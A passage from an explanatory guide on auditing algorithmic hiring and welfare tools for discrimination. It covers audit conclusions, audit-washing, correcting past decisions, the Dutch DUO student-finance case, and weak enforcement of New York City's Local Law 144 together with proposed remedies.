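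| Qualified | The deployer met the criteria except for a specific, limited problem, or the auditor could not check one limited part | Records for one of 14 offices were missing |
| Adverse | The deployer failed a criterion in a way that affects the overall result | The tool penalised career breaks and the employer could not justify it |
| No conclusion | The missing evidence could change the overall result | The employer had deleted all rejected applications |

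If a standard requires a deployer to meet every criterion, as in a criterion audit, a single failure makes the overall conclusion adverse, and an auditor who calls it "qualified" understates the failure.

An auditor should decline to conclude if the test copy differs from the live system in unknown ways, if the deployer chose which cases the auditor saw, or if so many people's group membership is unknown that the ratio could be almost anything. But a deployer that expects an adverse conclusion may withhold records to prevent the auditor from reaching one. The report should say who withheld what, and a law that requires an audit should treat the requirement as unmet if the audit reaches no conclusion. If the evidence already proves one serious breach, the auditor should report it even if the rest remains unknown.

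### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn of *audit-washing* in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. An inadequate audit falsely assures people that an organisation obeys laws or norms, so the organisation gets credit without doing the work needed to comply. At worst, the audit helps to excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce.

When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case with a company, it often requires an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although the company had lost several court rulings over its services during the same period. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals. An employer whose goal is to apply the same cut-off to everyone could pass a similar assessment even if its cut-off excludes most women.

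Even a critical audit can have little effect. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, formerly of the ACLU, and Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart. Their 2020 report was harsh, but nobody had set benchmarks and Facebook did not have to follow the recommendations. Rashad Robinson of the civil rights group Color of Change called the report "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

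An audit report can set a deadline for correcting each failure, name the person responsible and specify a test of whether the correction worked. The deployer should then have to say publicly whether it accepts or rejects each recommendation, and why.

Defenders of publication reply that a flawed audit is better than none if outsiders can read it. New York City's experience supports this. One employer there had to publish its audit, which allowed researchers to discover that it relied on random numbers. The argument is weaker if deployers can hide their worst results. It also relies on outsiders to check the audits, and few will spend hundreds of hours doing so. It is a good argument for publishing full results, but not for accepting weak methods.

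### Correcting the system and past decisions

Once an auditor finds unlawful discrimination, the deployer has to stop it, and then deal with the people it has already harmed.

1. **Suspend.** If the use itself is forbidden, the deployer should stop immediately. A welfare agency should also restart payments that it suspended because of the tool. Verma and colleagues note that harm can spread while people wait for an audit of a live system to lead to corrections, so the auditor should report urgent findings before the final report is ready.
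2. **Change or replace.** The example employer can remove the career-break penalty. If nobody can find the cause of a gap, it may have to replace the tool.
3. **Re-decide past cases.** The employer rescores every rejected application without the penalty. Suppose 19 women and 7 men would now reach 80. It should reconsider all 26, because helping only the women would treat the men worse because of their sex.
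4. **Compensate.** Most of the jobs are gone, but the employer can offer interviews for new ones and pay for the lost chance.
5. **Retest.** Someone other than the people who made the correction should check that it worked.

For the fourth step, suppose the employer hired 12 of the 157 people who passed, for a job that pays $50,000 a year. With the other 26 included, each person would have had roughly a 12 in 183 chance of being hired, or 6.6 percent. Multiplying a year's pay by that chance gives about $3,300. A court might calculate the loss quite differently, especially for an applicant who was clearly better than the people hired.

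Retesting can take longer than the correction. Suppose the corrected tool passes 87 of 1,000 men and 70 of 1,000 women in the following year, with the cut-off adjusted to keep the shortlist the same length. The impact ratio is 0.80, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09, so a full year of outcomes cannot confirm that the gap has closed. The auditor can find out much sooner whether the tool still penalises career breaks by adding them to test applications and checking whether the scores change.

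### The Dutch student-finance case

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, had to correct more than ten years of decisions about students suspected of claiming the larger grant while still living with their parents. Van Bekkum's simplified example is based on this case. From 2012, DUO used a risk profile that gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Staff used the scores to choose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited the students' addresses. Students who DUO decided were living at home had to repay money and could be fined.

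In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the accused students represented by a group of lawyers had a migration background. This was a strong warning, but it did not measure the profile's effect, because students who hire lawyers may differ from others under investigation. DUO stopped using the profile, and the government ordered outside investigations.

The consultancy PwC examined the process, and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit studied the risk profile. After their reports in March 2024, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised for indirect discrimination.

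The first audit had no data on students' migration background. For a follow-up in May 2024, the national statistics office linked DUO's records on more than 250,000 students to its own and supplied totals for each group. Students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores and been selected for checks more often than students of Dutch origin. The profile's factors were related to origin. For example, students with a non-European background were more likely to be in vocational education.

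In November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO's selection of students for checks was discriminatory and unlawful. It reported that DUO had selected 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, based partly on the algorithm. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

The government treated the evidence from the checks as unlawfully obtained and did not try to work out which of these students had really lived at home, so some who had broken the rules would get their money back too. Checking where thousands of people had lived years earlier would have been slow and unreliable, though repaying rule-breakers may seem unfair to students who never claimed the larger grant. DUO switched to choosing students for checks at random, which also gives it an unbiased estimate of how common misuse is.

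The comparison that revealed the difference did not require access to a complicated model. DUO could have asked the statistics office for similar totals during the first years it used the profile.

### When to audit again

The deployer should arrange a new audit, or at least repeat the affected tests, after any of these events:

- The provider changes the model, or the deployer changes an input or the cut-off.
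- The deployer starts using the tool for a different decision, type of job or region.
- The mix of applicants changes markedly.
- Several complaints describe the same problem.
- A court ruling or new law changes a criterion.

For the example employer, a reasonable schedule might be as follows.

| When | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before each new version or cut-off | Paired tests, and pass rates when the tool rescores past applications | Employer, using the auditor's method |
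| Every month | Missing data, complaints and unexpected changes in settings | Employer |
| Every quarter | Pass rates at each stage since the last change, with confidence intervals | Employer, which sends the results to the auditor |
| Every year | Full audit, including whether earlier corrections still work | External auditor |

Checking pass rates every month would add little. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women a year, about eight men and five women would pass in an average month, too few to reveal even the large gap in the example. Frequent tests, like tests of many groups, also cause false alarms. With twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 percent level, a fair tool would have a 46 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm, so the employer should treat a single surprising month only as a reason to look at the files.

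### New York City and "null compliance"

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audits, but it has been hard to tell which employers comply. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

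The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

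The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer with no visible audit may:

- not use an automated tool
- use one without knowing about the law
- have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- send its notices by email or post
- have put the documents where few people will find them.

Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Employers judge for themselves whether they give a tool's output enough weight for the law to apply, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would have to publish an audit.

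The researchers also worked with Consumer Reports to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Some employers seem to withhold audits. In a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Another employer removed a report with impact ratios below 0.8. Lawyers may advise a client that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. The maximum penalty for a year of daily violations is about $547,500, but if the chance of being caught is one in 100, the expected penalty is about $5,500.

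### The 2025 review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

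The department mostly waited for complaints. It received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, as Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports. One reason may be that complaints did not reach it. State auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls went to the wrong place. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

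The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality and independence of the audits, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits. The department took the companies' names from lists published by Cornell University and the ACLU, so it did not check employers that had published nothing.

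Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said it had not received many complaints. Given what happened to the test calls, the lack of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help deciding which tools the law covered, but the state's auditors found that it rarely did.

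The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, use the technology office's expertise, monitor the annual deadline, and interview employers and watch their tools in use. It declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the state had found, though it might look at some. Timko and Schmidt report the comptroller's view that the law allows the department to act without a complaint, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that it does not.

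### What the city has changed since

The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* now lists three grounds for complaint: no audit, no published summary and no notice. It also links to an online form. The page helps people who know that an employer used a tool, but a rejected applicant who received no notice may not know that.

Sam Levine became commissioner of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but none about hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy stressed enforcing existing laws. By November, the department had more money and staff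 and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm includes automated decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools.

A city council bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties itself. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but does not change how the city enforces the audit law.

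The department can now investigate more than it could in 2025, but it is too early to say whether more employers are complying. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation was still telling employers that compliance could tighten if the department carried out the comptroller's recommendations.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
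| Central register of audits | Applicants and researchers could find every published audit in one place | Employers that publish nothing would be absent, for unknown reasons |
| Duty to file | An employer that filed nothing would be in breach, if the duty also covered those claiming an exemption | False statements |
| Spot checks by the regulator | Someone would test what employers say, including those nobody complains about | The regulator needs skilled staff and access to records |
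| Private lawsuits | Harmed applicants could get compensation | Few applicants know enough to sue |

Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository and a standard format for audits. They would also define covered tools by what they do, such as scoring applicants, so an employer could not escape the law by saying it gives the score little weight.

A register alone would not solve null compliance. New York City already publishes an annual report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report their own tools and says the March 2026 report documented a record number. The increase may reflect more tools or better reporting.

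A better rule would require every employer above a certain size to file one of three short statements each year: that it uses no automated hiring tool, that it uses one and attaches the audit, or that it uses one but claims an exemption and explains why. Filing would take honest employers a little time, and the size threshold could exclude most small employers.

The department could then check a random sample of the statements. If it examined 200 employers that had filed no audit and found that 30 should have, it could estimate that about 15 percent of such employers were in breach, give or take 5 percentage points. Nobody can currently calculate that figure. The checks would also make it riskier for employers to withhold an audit.

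Private lawsuits are a useful addition because Local Law 144's penalties do not compensate applicants. The law gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit, but they can sue for discrimination. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that employers can be liable for a tool's discriminatory impact unless they have specific evidence that its use is job-related and necessary. Employers must also show that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need, whereas under federal law the applicant must prove that such a practice exists.

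Stronger lawsuits could give employers another reason to hide their audits. Wright and colleagues suggest that some form of *safe harbour*, or legal protection for those who publish, might reduce that incentive. But if the safe harbour stopped applicants from using a published ratio in court, they would lose one of the audit law's main benefits. A narrower protection could reduce the penalties for employers that publish a bad result and correct it promptly, while still letting the people they rejected claim compensation.
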